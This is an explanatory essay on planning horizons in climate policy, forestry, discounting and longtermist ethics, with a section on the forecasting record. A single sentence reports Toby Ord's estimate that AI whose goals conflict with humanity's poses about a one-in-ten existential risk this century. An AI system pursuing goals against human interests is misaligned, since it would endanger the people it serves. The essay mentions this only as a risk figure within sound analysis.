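# Planning for decades, centuries and millennia: AI governance and emergency preparedness

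## What is a planning horizon, and how long are real plans?

A planning horizon is how far ahead planners take consequences into account or set targets. A household budget may have a horizon of a month, while a national climate law may have one of several decades. In the governance of artificial intelligence (AI) and in emergency preparedness, people disagree about how long the horizon should be. Some writers argue that societies should plan a hundred or even a thousand years ahead, because a catastrophe or a sufficiently powerful AI system could determine how civilisation develops for at least that long. Others reply that nobody can plan beyond a few decades, or that future AI will surpass human planners and make their plans irrelevant.

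A plan's length changes what it can contain. A ten-year plan has tasks and budgets, with named people responsible for them. A hundred-year plan has targets and dates by which somebody must review them. There is little point in assigning tasks for its later stages, because most of the people who will carry them out are not yet born. A thousand-year plan has little beyond conditions to preserve, such as fertile soil or institutions that later people can still reform. The political scientist Bruce Tonn took up the idea of a thousand-year plan in 2004, before setting out a framework for very long-term policy in *Futures sustainability* (2007). In the forum essay *A practical guide to long-term planning* (2021), weeatquince, who had spent two years researching long-term thinking and advising government officials on it, writes that a billion-year plan would be practically the same document as a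 million-year or a thousand-year one.

### Four lengths inside one plan

The phrase "a fifty-year plan" conflates four lengths of time that rarely match: how far the forecast reaches, how far ahead the planners take consequences into account, how long the commitment binds anyone, and how long the responsible institution lasts.

Forestry England's *Heart of the Forest*, a plan for six woodlands covering 398 hectares in the English Midlands, uses several planning horizons. Forestry England, the public body that manages the state's forests in England, used a model to list the tree species most likely to suit the local climate in 2080, 55 years after the plan's start in 2025. The foresters' own intentions extend up to fifty years ahead. The binding part is much shorter, because the Forestry Commission, which checks each plan against the legal standards, gives full approval for ten years of operations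 and only outline approval for years ten to fifty. The Commission has no closing date, and it explains in *Thriving for the Future* that it stands at arm's length from government so that it can plan with the slow growth of trees in mind.

Analysts choose how far ahead to count a policy's consequences, and that choice can change the answer a good deal. Britain's seventh carbon budget is a legal cap on the country's greenhouse gas emissions from 2038 to 2042. Government analysts compared it with abandoning net zero, Britain's goal of removing as much greenhouse gas from the air as it emits by 2050. Evans (2026), in *Q&A*, reports that they found a net benefit of £865bn counting up to 2050 and £1,520bn counting up to 2060. The extra ten years raised the total by three quarters because early investments go on saving fuel. Official analysis often stops far sooner. The UK Treasury estimates a policy's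 effects for only five years, weeatquince reports, and the government's calculator for the impact of regulations stops after ten.

The analysis behind the carbon budget looked ahead to the 2040s, but its gas price forecast failed within two years. The analysts used projections from 2024, which put wholesale gas at 75p a therm in 2025 and 70p by 2030. Evans notes that gas actually cost about 85p in 2025 and 115p by early June 2026, after the attack on Iran had pushed it as high as 150p. This error would have weakened a plan that depended on cheap gas, but it happened to strengthen the case for the carbon budget, since expensive gas makes it more worthwhile to stop burning gas. The analysts' high-price scenario, with gas at up to about 110p, put the net benefit to 2050 at £1,035bn.

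A commitment lasts only as long as somebody upholds it. The *Climate Change Act 2008* requires the Secretary of State to ensure that net emissions in 2050 are at least 100% below the 1990 level. According to weeatquince, British ministers expect to stay in post for 18 months to two years, so a dozen or more people may hold that duty between now and 2050. A minister can change the percentage by order, but only with Parliament's approval, after taking expert advice, and on limited grounds, chiefly significant developments in climate science or in European or international law or policy. Any future Parliament can also repeal the Act. The BBC's *Tories pledge to scrap landmark climate legislation* reports that the Conservative Party has promised to repeal it and that Reform UK has promised to scrap the net-zero targets.

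### How planners layer a long plan

Planners cope with these mismatched lengths by planning in less detail the further ahead they look. weeatquince finds nearly the same arrangement in almost every long-term plan. The top level is a vision, often with no date. The next is one or more targets 10 to 30 years out, followed by more detailed targets a few years ahead, and then implementation plans, which set out programmes and spending. In well-managed cases, somebody also checks progress and holds the planners to account.

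British climate policy combines a target for 2050 with a series of five-year carbon budgets. The government originally envisaged a 60% cut by 2050, the *Climate Change Act 2008* as first enacted required at least 80%, and a Conservative government raised that to net zero in 2019. Carbon Brief's *Factcheck* (2025) describes how the budgets work. Ministers must set each one twelve years in advance, so that firms and departments have time to prepare, and the five-year period leaves more room for a bad year than an annual limit would. The Climate Change Committee, an independent advisory body that Parliament created in the same Act, recommends the level of each budget. Ministers may set a different level if they explain why, though none has yet done so.

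As energy secretary, Miliband (2026) laid the seventh carbon budget before Parliament on 2 June. It caps emissions at 535 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, about 87% below 1990 levels, and he described it as the next interim target on the way to 2050. The budget became law on 24 June, according to Climate Change Laws of the World's *The Seventh Carbon Budget* (2026). In the Climate Change Committee's *Response to Parliament passing the Seventh Carbon Budget into law*, the Committee's chair, Nigel Topping, said that "the priority now is delivery."

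He had reason to say so, because Britain's record is weakest on delivery. In July 2022 the High Court ruled the plan for the sixth budget (2033 to 2037) unlawful because it lacked detail on how the country would meet the target, and in May 2024 it ruled against the revised version. Ministers published a third in October 2025. It relies on technologies that remove carbon dioxide from the air expanding rapidly after 2030, and the Climate Change Committee's *Progress in reducing emissions* (2026) criticises the lack of detail on how that will happen. Policies at the bottom of a layered plan can also change quickly while the target above them remains law. On 28 October 2026, four months after the seventh budget became law, the Chancellor, John Healey, announced a "new course on energy" to keep bills low, as Carbon Brief's *UK budget 2026* (2026) reports.

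Still, Britain met its first three carbon budgets, for 2008 to 2022, under governments of both main parties. That does not prove that the budgets caused the cuts in emissions, and Evans adds that most of the cuts came from the power sector, as the country stopped burning coal. Most of the cuts in heating, transport and industry are still to come.

Forestry plans have the same layers, but the longest extends further. When it launched a resilience strategy in November 2025, Forestry England (2025) spoke of safeguarding the nation's forests for centuries. Its medium-term targets, in *Growing the future*, run only to 2031: 5,000 hectares of new woodland and 5.5 million cubic metres of certified timber. Plans for single forests connect the two. Forestry England's *Birklands Forest Plan*, which covers 587 hectares in Nottinghamshire, contains proposals for fifty years, but the foresters have permission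 to fell only until 8 October 2034. They will assess the need for thinning every five years. In the Midlands woodlands, foresters assign each operation to a five-year period within the ten approved years, not to a particular year. They review the plan halfway through its term and renew it at the end, and the local forester writes a detailed operational plan just before each job.

The recent history of those Midlands woodlands shows why such caution is needed. Foresters established most of them within the past 23 years. Disease is now killing the ash and stripping the needles from the Corsican pine, two species that dominate parts of the area. Forestry England counts 38 hectares of badly infected ash and expects that replacing them will reduce the woods' productive capacity for thirty years. Anyone who had set a fifty-year schedule of species and felling dates at planting would have had to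 abandon it less than halfway through.

### The thirty-year ceiling on targets

weeatquince adds an observation that bears directly on the case for planning over centuries: targets seem to stop at roughly thirty years. Longer forecasts do influence decisions, as climate projections to 2100 have, but planners rarely set a target more than three decades out. Many stop well short of that. The British government's 2021 review of defence and foreign policy had a vision for 2030, nine years off, and the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals of 2015 also end in 2030.

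The evidence for a thirty-year ceiling is thin. It consists of examples, most of them British, and a similar claim in the book *The Good Ancestor*. The guide doesn't survey plans, so it has no count of how many go further, and some of its own examples do. weeatquince calls the net-zero target a plan of about forty years, and Parliament set its first target for 2050 in 2008, 42 years ahead. A few forest plans cover thirty or fifty years. Thames Estuary 2100, the Environment Agency's plan for tidal flooding, runs to the end of the century, but it is an adaptive plan, meaning the Agency states in advance which observations will change it and what it will then do. Thirty years is best treated as a rule of thumb for fixed targets.

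weeatquince thinks planners stop there because experience has taught them that, with the future so uncertain, the best people can do in most contexts is to be in a good position in about thirty years and leave their successors to deal with what comes after. The guide also offers some support for a second explanation, that political incentives discourage longer plans. Ministers expect to be gone within two years, and civil servants complained to weeatquince that they could not work on the long term because ministers had neither asked for it nor set any long-term goals. If such incentives set the limit, bodies with other incentives might plan further. Forestry and climate policy offer a partial test, because people in both fields have good reasons to look a long way ahead, yet their plans still concentrate on the next few decades. This favours the explanation from uncertainty, but only somewhat,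 since the same governments make the forest plans and set the climate targets.

A short-term target can also serve a long-term concern. For example, weeatquince points out that governments are trying to prevent disaster in 2100 by setting targets for 2050. In reply to the guide, the philosopher Toby Ord said that longtermists, people who give great weight to the distant future, mostly use the long view to choose which problems to work on. The work itself may then have a near-term goal. Someone could choose to work on nuclear disarmament for the sake of the far future, for example, and then spend their effort on restoring one lapsed arms treaty. So even if the ceiling is real, it limits what planners can usefully fix in advance but doesn't settle how far ahead they should care.

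### Three AI terms and the arithmetic of yearly risk

Three terms recur in arguments about AI and the long term. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best human experts at almost every cognitive task. Transformative AI is AI capable enough to change civilisation, for instance by doubling the pace of technological progress. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential.

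They also use yearly rates, whose effects over long periods are unintuitive. The annual hazard is the chance each year of an event, such as an institution closing or a flood. If the hazard *h* is the same every year and the years are independent, the chance of getting through one year without the event is 1 − *h*. The chance for two years is (1 − *h*)², and for *T* years it is (1 − *h*)^*T*.

| Annual hazard | Survival after 10 years | After 30 years | After 100 years | After 1,000 years |
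|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 97% | 90.5% | 37% |
| 1% | 90% | 74% | 37% | 0.004% |

Over a decade the two hazards are hard to tell apart. Over a millennium the chance of survival is better than one in three under the lower hazard and about one in 23,000 under the higher. The 37% appears twice because survival falls to about that level when the number of years equals one divided by the annual hazard. At 0.1% a year, the chance of the end coming within a thousand years is therefore 63%, not the 100% you would get by multiplying 0.1% by 1,000.

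A guide by weeatquince suggests that a charitable fund could pass its money forward about 300 years at a rate of 0.7% a year. If the whole 0.7% is the risk of failure, the fund has a 12% chance of lasting that long. A commenter, Michael St Jules, pointed out that donors can start several funds, which makes it much more likely that at least one survives. With ten funds, the chance is 73% if they fail independently, but a war or a change in the law could easily close all ten at once.

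Real hazards change over time, and usually nobody knows them well to begin with. Suppose an institution's annual hazard is equally likely to be 0.1% or 1%. Its chance of surviving a thousand years is 18%, the average of the two survival chances in the table, and nearly all of that comes from the possibility that the hazard is 0.1%. A constant hazard of 0.55%, the average of the two hazards, would give only a 0.4% chance. Over long periods, optimistic scenarios account for almost all of the cases in which anything survives, even when they are no more probable than the others.

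A discount rate is the yearly percentage by which analysts reduce a future cost or benefit to compare it with a present one. The British government's standard rate is 3.5%. At a constant 3.5%, a £1,000 benefit is worth £709 today if it arrives in ten years, £32 if it arrives in a hundred, and about a trillionth of a pound if it arrives in a thousand.

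## Why plan for centuries at all?

A benefit a thousand years away carries almost no weight in an ordinary cost-benefit analysis that discounts at 3.5% a year. People who want to plan that far ahead therefore have to show that the stakes are enormous or that the discounting is mistaken, and most try to do both. Their other arguments depend less on distant generations. Some harms build up too slowly to matter within a short plan, and some disasters are so rare that most short plans end before one happens.

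### The number of people still to live

The best-known argument starts from how long humanity may last. In *The case for strong longtermism* (2021), the philosophers Greaves and MacAskill compare 5,000 years of recorded history with the more than 200,000 years still to come if humanity lasts as long as a typical mammal species. The Earth may stay habitable for a billion years. If the population holds at ten billion and people live for eighty years, 25 trillion people would live during the next 200,000 years, about 3,000 for each person alive now.

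The case for a policy of planning centuries ahead depends on three premises: people count equally whenever they are born, the future has a fair chance of containing a great many of them, and something we do now will predictably improve their lives or make it more likely that they live at all. The third attracts the most doubt because it is far from clear that anyone can steer events centuries away.

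Strong longtermism is the view that the most important feature of what we do today is its effect on the far future. In *Summary*, which covers Greaves and MacAskill's paper, Thornley separates two versions of this view. According to the axiological version, far-future effects matter most to how good our actions are, and according to the deontic version, they matter most to what we ought to do. Someone could accept the first and reject the second, for instance because they think a government owes more to its own citizens than to strangers in the year 3000. Greaves and MacAskill defend both versions, even if the "far future" begins only a hundred years from now. Their view therefore gives no more support to a thousand-year plan than to one that aims to leave the world in good order in 2126.

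### Slow harms and rare disasters

Tonn argues that short-term plans can miss slow harms, using oil, sea level and rainforest as examples. Oil supplies may look manageable over ten years but run out within a thousand. Rising seas may not be devastating in the next fifty years, but he expects them to cover large parts of countries like Bangladesh within a thousand if warming continues. If, for illustration, loggers cleared 0.3% of the remaining forest each year, the loss would be 3% after a decade and 9% after thirty years, which might seem tolerable in a short-term plan, but 95% after a thousand years.

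This assumes that nobody reacts, so the damage continues at the same rate, which is hard to believe over a thousand years. People change fuels when the old one gets expensive. Irreversibility is a better reason for concern. Later generations can replant a forest, but they can't bring back the species that died with it, so there is a case for keeping their choices open even when we have no idea what they will want. Economists use real options analysis to estimate what keeping a choice open is worth and compare that with the cost of doing so. *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026), an independent study for the British Treasury, recommends this method over ordinary discounting for extinction and for lock-in, a state that is very hard to reverse once reached.

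Rare disasters raise a different problem, because the public pays for a defence at the start but is protected for decades. Suppose a disaster has a 0.1% chance of happening each year and would do £100bn of damage, and a £1.5bn defence would prevent all of that damage for a century. The defence saves an average of £100m a year. An analyst who counts five years finds £500m of benefits and rejects it, while one who counts the full century finds £10bn, before discounting, and approves it. They agree about the risk and differ only in how many years of protection they count. This is a good argument for a horizon as long as the defence will last, usually decades or a century, but a weak one for a horizon of a thousand years.

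### Ord's case for existential security

In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord estimates the risk of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about one in six. The largest source is AI whose goals conflict with ours, which he puts at about one in ten. He puts all natural risks together, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, at about one in 10,000. These are his own judgements, and he warns that each could easily be three times too high or too low.

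Ord's figure is for the coming century only. If the risk stayed at that level, the chance of surviving one century would be 5/6, and of surviving ten, (5/6)^10, or about 16%. That is equivalent to an annual risk of 0.18%, with an average wait of about 550 years before the catastrophe.

If a great effort halves the risk for this century, but it then returns to one in six, the chance of lasting ten centuries rises only to 18%. If the risk instead stays at one in six this century and then falls permanently to the natural level of one in 10,000, the chance is 83%. Over a millennium, a lasting reduction matters far more than a temporary one. Ord calls a state of lasting low risk existential security, and he thinks humanity should reach it before spending a long period deciding what to do with its future, since survivors can correct most other mistakes.

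Ord's argument supports building safeguards that can last for centuries, even though the first dangers they must address are close. The argument depends heavily on how high the risk is and whether it can be lowered permanently. If the risk stays at one in eighteen per century, humanity has a 56% chance of surviving ten centuries. At one in two, the chance is 0.1%. If nobody can lower the risk permanently, because new technologies add dangers as fast as people remove old ones, even excellent work today gives humanity a few extra centuries on average rather than a vast future.

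### Tonn's thousand-year programme

Tonn has made the most explicit attempt to say what a thousand-year plan would contain. He starts from a much more distant goal, which is for life from Earth to settle outside the solar system before the sun makes the Earth uninhabitable. He calls this "transcending oblivion". Finding a new home could alone take from several thousand to hundreds of thousands of years. He derives three principles from this goal: ensuring the survival of Earth-life into the distant future, ensuring the survival of *Homo sapiens* (including any species that succeeds it), and protecting Earth-life's potential to outlive the planet.

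Since Earth-life comes first, Tonn has to ask whether it would be better off without humans. Let *p* be the chance that humans avoid extinction and carry life beyond the Earth, *q* the chance that intelligent life would evolve again if humans died out, and *r* the chance that these successors would carry life beyond the Earth. Human extinction would help only if *q* × *r* were greater than *p*. If the successors were no more capable than humans, *r* would equal *p*, and *q* × *p* would be smaller than *p* because *q* is less than one. So humans should try to survive. The duty to Earth-life is an assumption, as it was in *Distant futures and the environment* (Tonn, 2002), where Tonn first built an environmental ethic on it. Readers who don't share it have much less reason to accept the first and third principles.

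He then lists threats to each principle. Habitat destruction, invasive species and rapid climate change threaten biodiversity. Nuclear war, asteroids and virulent pathogens threaten humans. He doubts that many of these could kill everyone on their own and worries more about an unlucky sequence. People could also lose the potential to leave Earth if they burned all the concentrated fuel or lost their scientific knowledge. Tonn thinks we have about a thousand years to build a sustainable society before technological civilisation collapses. Much of the case for his horizon depends on that deadline, but he offers no calculation for it.

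His planning response, for which he cites his earlier article *Integrated 1000-year planning* (2004), has fourteen parts. Nine concern the planet's resources: biodiversity, land use, where settlements grow, population, clean energy, greenhouse gases, oceans, nuclear and hazardous waste, and fresh water. The other five are to prevent massive loss of life, expand our knowledge of space and our presence there, defend the Earth against objects from space, guard against other extreme risks such as runaway nanotechnology, and preserve scientific and technical knowledge. Planners must make the parts consistent, so that the energy plan agrees with the carbon plan and the carbon plan with the land-use plan. Towns would still plan their own schools and roads. Society would also set a ceiling on the risk of human extinction (his example is one in ten billion) and devote more resources to the programme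 whenever the risk rose above it.

All this would require a different economy and different politics. Tonn thinks at least 20% of American workers could work on the programme, in an economy that uses far less energy and material and no longer aims to increase national product. A new government could not reverse long-term policies. Because nobody knows which political system could keep to such a plan, he would treat every national government as an experiment and replace those that failed. He calculates that testing 100 systems 100 times each, for 300 years a time, would take fifty rounds across 200 countries, or 15,000 years, and concedes that we don't have that long. He doesn't explain who would judge the experiments, or who would end one that its own citizens wanted to keep.

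People would have to change too. In a survey by Tonn and his colleagues, almost 600 people said how many years ahead they thought of when they heard that people should be more concerned about the future. The median answer was ten years and the mean fourteen. This one question about a phrase is weak evidence for Tonn's conclusion that most people consider a future only if they expect to be in it, and for his suggestion that lifespans may need to reach 150 to 200 years before anyone takes a millennium seriously.

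Tonn's list is more useful as a guide to what should survive than as a schedule of work. One of his examples is also out of date. He wrote in 2007 that humanity would have no defence against asteroids "any time soon" and that only a very long view would justify starting on one. NASA changed an asteroid's orbit in a test in 2022, so starting early was worthwhile and didn't require a thousand-year plan.

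### What discounting does to distant benefits

Tonn condemns economists for discounting moral obligations to future generations, which he regards as selfishness presented as rational theory. His complaint treats several reasons for discounting as one, though some are much better than others. The British government separates them with a version of a formula named after the economist Frank Ramsey, which HM Treasury's *Discounting Green Book supplementary guidance* (2026) gives in full. Written in one line, it is *r* = *δ* + *L* + *μg*, where *r* is the discount rate, *g* is the expected yearly growth in consumption per person, and *μ* measures how fast an extra pound loses value as people get richer. If *μ* is 1, an extra pound does half as much good for someone twice as rich.

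| Part of the rate | Reason for discounting | Yearly rate | Share of a benefit left after 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| *δ* | Impatience, or "pure time preference" | 0.5% | 61% |
| *L* | Catastrophes and other risks outside the appraisal | 1.0% | 37% |
| *μg* | Later people will be richer (1.0 × 2.0%) | 2.0% | 14% |
| All three | | 3.5% | 3% |

Impatience is the hardest part of the discount rate to defend morally, since it gives people's welfare less weight merely because they live later. HM Treasury accepts some of this criticism and follows the Stern Review, a 2006 study of climate economics, in holding that impatience cannot justify large, irreversible transfers of wealth from the future to the present. Its guidance of February 2026 asks analysts to repeat any appraisal longer than fifty years with impatience (*δ*) set to zero. But if the discount rate is constant over time, this only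 raises the weight of a benefit in a hundred years from about 3% to about 5% of its weight today, because most of the discounting comes from risk and growth.

An impartial planner can reasonably discount the benefits of a new bypass for both of those reasons. There may be nobody left to drive on it, and if growth continues at 2%, the drivers of 2126 will be about seven times as rich as we are. But a plan to prevent a catastrophe changes the risk that *L* is supposed to measure, and its benefits arrive in the cases where people would otherwise be poor or dead. Freeman and Groom recommend lower discount rates for pandemic preparedness and similar protection for this reason.

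Nobody knows the right discount rate for the next century, and that uncertainty lowers the rate a planner should use. Suppose 1% and 5%, compounded continuously, are equally likely, and whichever is right will hold throughout. A £100 benefit in a hundred years is worth £36.79 today at 1% and 67p at 5%. The average is £18.73, which is equivalent to using a single rate of about 1.7% (−ln 0.1873 ÷ 100). Discounting at 3%, the average of the two rates, would give only £4.98. Over a thousand years the 5% case adds almost nothing to the average, and the effective rate falls to 1.07%. The same mathematics applies to an institution whose annual hazard is unknown.

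The result depends on the rate staying high or low for a long time. If it jumped between 1% and 5% at random every year, the jumps would largely cancel out and the effective rate would stay close to 3%. Freeman and Groom encountered this when they examined British consumption from 1830 to 2025. Ordinary fluctuations were too small and short-lived to justify much of a decline in the rate, but uncertainty about the future long-run growth regime justified a decline of about 0.75 percentage points over a century.

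Britain has used declining discount rates since 2003, and many governments have followed. France's official rate also starts to fall after thirty years, according to the Canadian site changingclimate.ca. On 28 October 2026, HM Treasury changed the rules in *The Green Book* (2013), its manual for appraising public projects. The University of York (2026) reports that the headline rate fell from 3.5% to 3% and that ministers will review it every five years. They accepted 15 of the reviewers' 23 recommendations in full and five more in part. The reviewers' rates for later years and for disaster protection, shown below, are advice that has not been confirmed as policy.

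| Years ahead | HM Treasury, February 2026 | Freeman and Groom, standard projects | Freeman and Groom, disaster protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–30 | 3.5% | 3.0% | 1.5% |
| 31–75 | 3.0% | 2.5% | 1.0% |
| 76–125 | 2.5% | 2.25% | 0.75% |
| Value today of £100 in 100 years | £5.10 | £7.80 | £34 |

Each rate applies only to the years in its row, so all three apply in turn to a benefit a century away. On the reviewers' figures, protection against disaster would count for more than four times as much as an ordinary benefit of the same size and date.

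Freeman and Groom would abandon the schedule beyond 125 years and analyse welfare directly, because small errors in the discount rate compound into huge ones. The Treasury's February guidance does include a set of rates that extends further, which excludes impatience and drops to 0.86% after year 300. Even at those rates, £1 million in a thousand years is worth about £9 today, so financial benefits cannot plausibly pay for a thousand-year plan. The case has to rest on survival, on keeping choices open, or on lives. Lives don't become less valuable as incomes rise, which is why the Treasury already applied a lower rate of 1.5% to health.

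### Moral objections

Many people think that those who are suffering now should come first. Tonn answers that the world must look after both present and future people, and compares attending only to the present to rearranging deckchairs on the Titanic, which assumes that disaster is coming. A more persuasive argument is that present and future people often need the same thing. If Ord's one-in-six risk of existential catastrophe were spread evenly over the century, someone with forty years left to live would have about a 7% chance of seeing one, which is reason enough to act for their own sake. The two groups' interests conflict when a plan is expensive and its benefits come late. Moving a fifth of American workers onto Tonn's programme would take many of them away from people who need help today, and if growth continues, some of the gains would go to people several times richer.

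Person-affecting ethics threatens the argument from numbers more directly. On this view, an act is worse only if it is worse for somebody. People who are never born lose nothing, so the 25 trillion possible lives add no weight to the case against extinction. A further difficulty is what the philosopher Derek Parfit called the non-identity problem. Big policies affect who meets whom and when they have children, and so who is born. If a society squandered resources for two centuries, the people then alive would never have existed under a thriftier policy. If their lives are still worth living, it is hard to say that the policy made any of them worse off.

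The usual reply on extinction is that it would kill everyone alive at the time, which any person-affecting view counts as a terrible harm. Many philosophers take the non-identity problem as a reason to doubt the strict view, because it implies that a government could poison the groundwater of 2300 without wronging anyone. Under a weaker principle that avoids this implication, we should not leave whoever lives later with worse lives than people could have had, but we have no duty to create more people. The arguments from slow harms and rare disasters keep most of their force under this principle, but the argument from numbers loses most of its force. The objection barely affects Tonn's argument because the duty he proposes is to Earth-life, though fewer people share that premise.

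Critics also argue that tiny probabilities of vast gains should not govern policy. A one-in-a-billion chance of securing those 25 trillion lives is worth 25,000 lives in expectation, so a ministry that maximised expected lives would choose it over rescuing 20,000 people for certain. Most of us would think that choice was wrong. Greaves and MacAskill treat this as one of the main objections to their view.

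Part of the answer is that the risks may not be tiny, and one in six certainly isn't. Any particular grant or law may still have only a minute chance of averting the catastrophe, as a critic can say, but the same is true of a single safety inspection at a nuclear reactor, and governments pay for inspections because together they cut the risk appreciably. Ignoring every probability below some cutoff wouldn't help either, because anyone could then divide a one-in-a-hundred risk into a million risks of one in a hundred million and dismiss them all.

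It makes more sense to judge a whole programme by how much it lowers the chance of disaster. The objection then has little force against pandemic preparedness but considerable force against Tonn's ceiling of one in ten billion. If that ceiling is annual, Ord's estimate is about 18 million times higher, and society would have to keep diverting resources with no clear stopping point. A government can reasonably ask for an estimate of how much a programme would reduce the risk, but that estimate is harder to make the further ahead the programme extends.

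## Can anyone predict or influence events that far ahead?

To predict what a programme would achieve in three hundred years, a planner has to know roughly what would happen without it and whether its effects would last that long. Researchers have tested how well people forecast over periods of up to 25 years, but there is almost no evidence for longer periods. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney writes that he knows of no data set of forecasts reaching more than a century ahead. Arguments about influence over centuries therefore depend on models and analogies.

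### What the forecasting record shows

In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, a report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2019) tried to assess how decades-old forecasts had turned out, but could learn very little. Many old forecasts are too vague to score. In 1964, for example, forecasters expected "reliable weather forecasts" to come into use between 1972 and 1988, but didn't say how accurate a reliable forecast would be. Others are precise but still hard to check. A 1967 forecast put the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000 at about 232 million. Researchers he commissioned found two sources for the true number, but the sources disagreed substantially, and one counted only people aged 15 and over.

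Forecasters also rarely gave probabilities, which makes their success rates hard to judge. Getting half of your predictions right is a good result if you gave each one a 50% chance, but a dreadful one if you gave each 90%. Most studies didn't compare the forecasts with a simple method, such as extending the existing trend, so nobody can tell whether the successful forecasts were difficult or obvious. The forecasters had little reason to try hard. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, nobody connected with even the best-known studies ever went back to check the results.

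These gaps weaken the case for confident pessimism as much as for confident optimism. Fye and colleagues concluded in 2013 that long-term forecasts did worse than random guesses, but Muehlhauser doesn't find their model of a random guess convincing. He also checked the popular claim that the accuracy of political experts in an earlier study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock fell to chance after five years. He found that it fell towards chance, but by less than he had assumed, and Tarsney adds that it stayed significantly above chance.

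Partly because Muehlhauser urged him to, Tetlock later returned to that project's longest-range forecasts. In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (2024), Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored predictions that 13 people made in 1988 and 34 made in 1997. The forecasters estimated how likely each of 21 countries or groups was to declare itself a nuclear power, backed by a test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also judged whether borders would move or regions would secede in 40 cases.

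The researchers used the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and what happened. Someone who gives an event a 90% chance scores 0.01 if it happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, so lower is better. Answering 50% to everything scores 0.25.

| | Nuclear proliferation | Borders and secession |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 42 (21 in each year) | 40 |
| Changed within 25 years | 5 (12%) | 9 (23%) |
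| Specialists' average score, all periods | 0.034 | 0.097 |
| Other forecasters' average score, all periods | 0.057 | 0.092 |

The proliferation specialists did well even at 25 years, with a score of about 0.05. A forecaster who knew in advance that 12% of the cases would change, and answered 12% every time, would have scored 0.105. The specialists also raised false alarms less often. When they gave a country more than a 50% chance of going nuclear, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the others. One forecaster wrote in 1997 that India and Pakistan were about to declare themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was five to ten years away. India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and North Korea did in 2006.

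Specialists in border disputes had no such advantage, and errors about borders grew two and a half times as fast over time. One explanation Tetlock and colleagues consider is that building a bomb depends on well-understood engineering, whereas nobody has equally firm principles for predicting when a state will break up.

This evidence is limited. The five nuclear changes come from only three countries, because both groups answered about Pakistan and North Korea. The fifteen specialists who took part spent about a minute on each country and could not give an answer between 0 and 10%. The researchers chose things that change slowly, and they attribute whatever predictability they found to "posing easy questions in a placid period of history." The study refutes the claim that nobody can forecast anything in politics 25 years ahead, but it gives little reason for confidence in forecasts about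 the year 2300.

The 1997 group also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat:

| Within | Proliferation specialists | Other forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% | 13% |
| 25 years | 11% | 18% |
| 50 years | 29% | 30% |
| 100 years | 40% | 42% |

No such attack happened in the first 25 years, so the specialists scored better. But their forecasts for the longer periods hardly differ from everyone else's, so knowing who did better up to 2022 doesn't help us choose between forecasts for 2097. And if a nuclear war had broken out by 2007, the specialists would have scored worse than the others, at 0.85 against 0.73. Nobody can tell from 25 peaceful years whether the annual risk was 5% and the world was lucky, or whether the risk was far smaller. For the disasters that most concern long-term planners, a good forecasting record is therefore weak evidence that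 the next forecast is right.

### How long an effect lasts

People can sometimes influence a future whose details they cannot foresee. For example, someone can plant an oak without knowing who will sit under it. The harder objection is that the effects of present actions "wash out". Later events may undo them, or the unforeseeable good and bad effects may balance, so that only the near-term effects matter to the decision.

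Some changes can obviously last. Tarsney notes that if he buried a corrosion-resistant object deep underground, he could be fairly confident of its position in a million years, but nobody would be better off. He doubts that important, lasting changes are impossible, and thinks it more plausible that people don't know enough to find them. For example, someone who knew the true odds of every outcome could write a book of instructions for the world's leaders, with enough new theorems and correct predictions to persuade them to follow it.

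In Tarsney's model, an action's effect persists until some later event cancels it. Suppose a campaign persuades a country to set up an independent flood agency. A later government might abolish the agency, or the country might eventually have created one anyway, in which case the campaign makes no difference from that date on. If cancellation has a constant yearly rate *r*, the effect has a chance of *e*^(−*rt*) of surviving *t* years and lasts 1/*r* years on average. That average is 100 years at a rate of 1% and 1,000 years at 0.1%. If the agency prevents £10m of damage a year for as long as the effect lasts, the campaign is worth an average of £1bn in the first case and £10bn in the second, before discounting.

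The same formula indicates how far ahead to count benefits. At a rate of 1% a year, 63% of the expected benefit comes in the first century and 95% within three centuries, so extending the analysis to a thousand years would add almost nothing. At 0.1%, less than a tenth comes in the first century, so an analysis that stopped there would leave out most of the reason to act.

Tarsney uses the idea to compare two ways of spending $1 million. Public health work in poor countries would add about 10,000 years of healthy life. Research on preventing a catastrophic pandemic would slightly raise the chance that civilisation still exists in a thousand years, and he counts only the benefits after that date. To estimate the increase, he supposes that all of humanity's work for a thousand years could raise the chance of survival by one percentage point. The $1 million buys 20,000 hours of work out of a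 total of 10^16, so it raises the chance by 2 × 10^−14, or two in a hundred trillion. He chose this figure to be unfavourable to the long-term option.

If people stay on Earth and live much as they do now, each year of civilisation contains about six billion years of healthy life. The grant's expected contribution is 6 billion × 2 × 10^−14, or 0.00012 healthy years per year. Its effect would have to last about 83 million years on average to match the 10,000 healthy years from public health. Tarsney calls this extremely demanding, because another intelligent species might well evolve on Earth sooner and make up for the loss of ours.

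| Assumptions | Highest yearly chance of cancellation at which the long-term grant wins | Average duration |
|---|---|---|
| People stay on Earth, cautious figures | 0.0000012% | 83 million years |
| People stay on Earth, the grant cuts the risk by one in ten billion, and each year is worth 100 times as much | 0.6% | 167 years |
| People settle other stars, cautious figures | 0.0135% | 7,400 years |

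The first two rows differ in only two guesses, and nobody has good evidence for either. Settling the stars has a large effect because the number of stars within reach grows with the cube of the distance travelled. In the version that includes settlement, Tarsney assumes that settlers leave in a thousand years, spread at a tenth of the speed of light and support 300 million people per star.

He then allows for uncertainty about which version is right. Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that people settle the stars and, if they do, a one-in-a-thousand chance that cancelling events occur no more than once in a million years on average. Those chances alone make the long-term grant worth about 47 times as much as the health grant. Tarsney concludes that someone who maximises expected value still has a case for acting on the far future, but that this case may rest on tiny probabilities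 of enormous gains. He shares some of the critics' unease about basing a choice on such probabilities.

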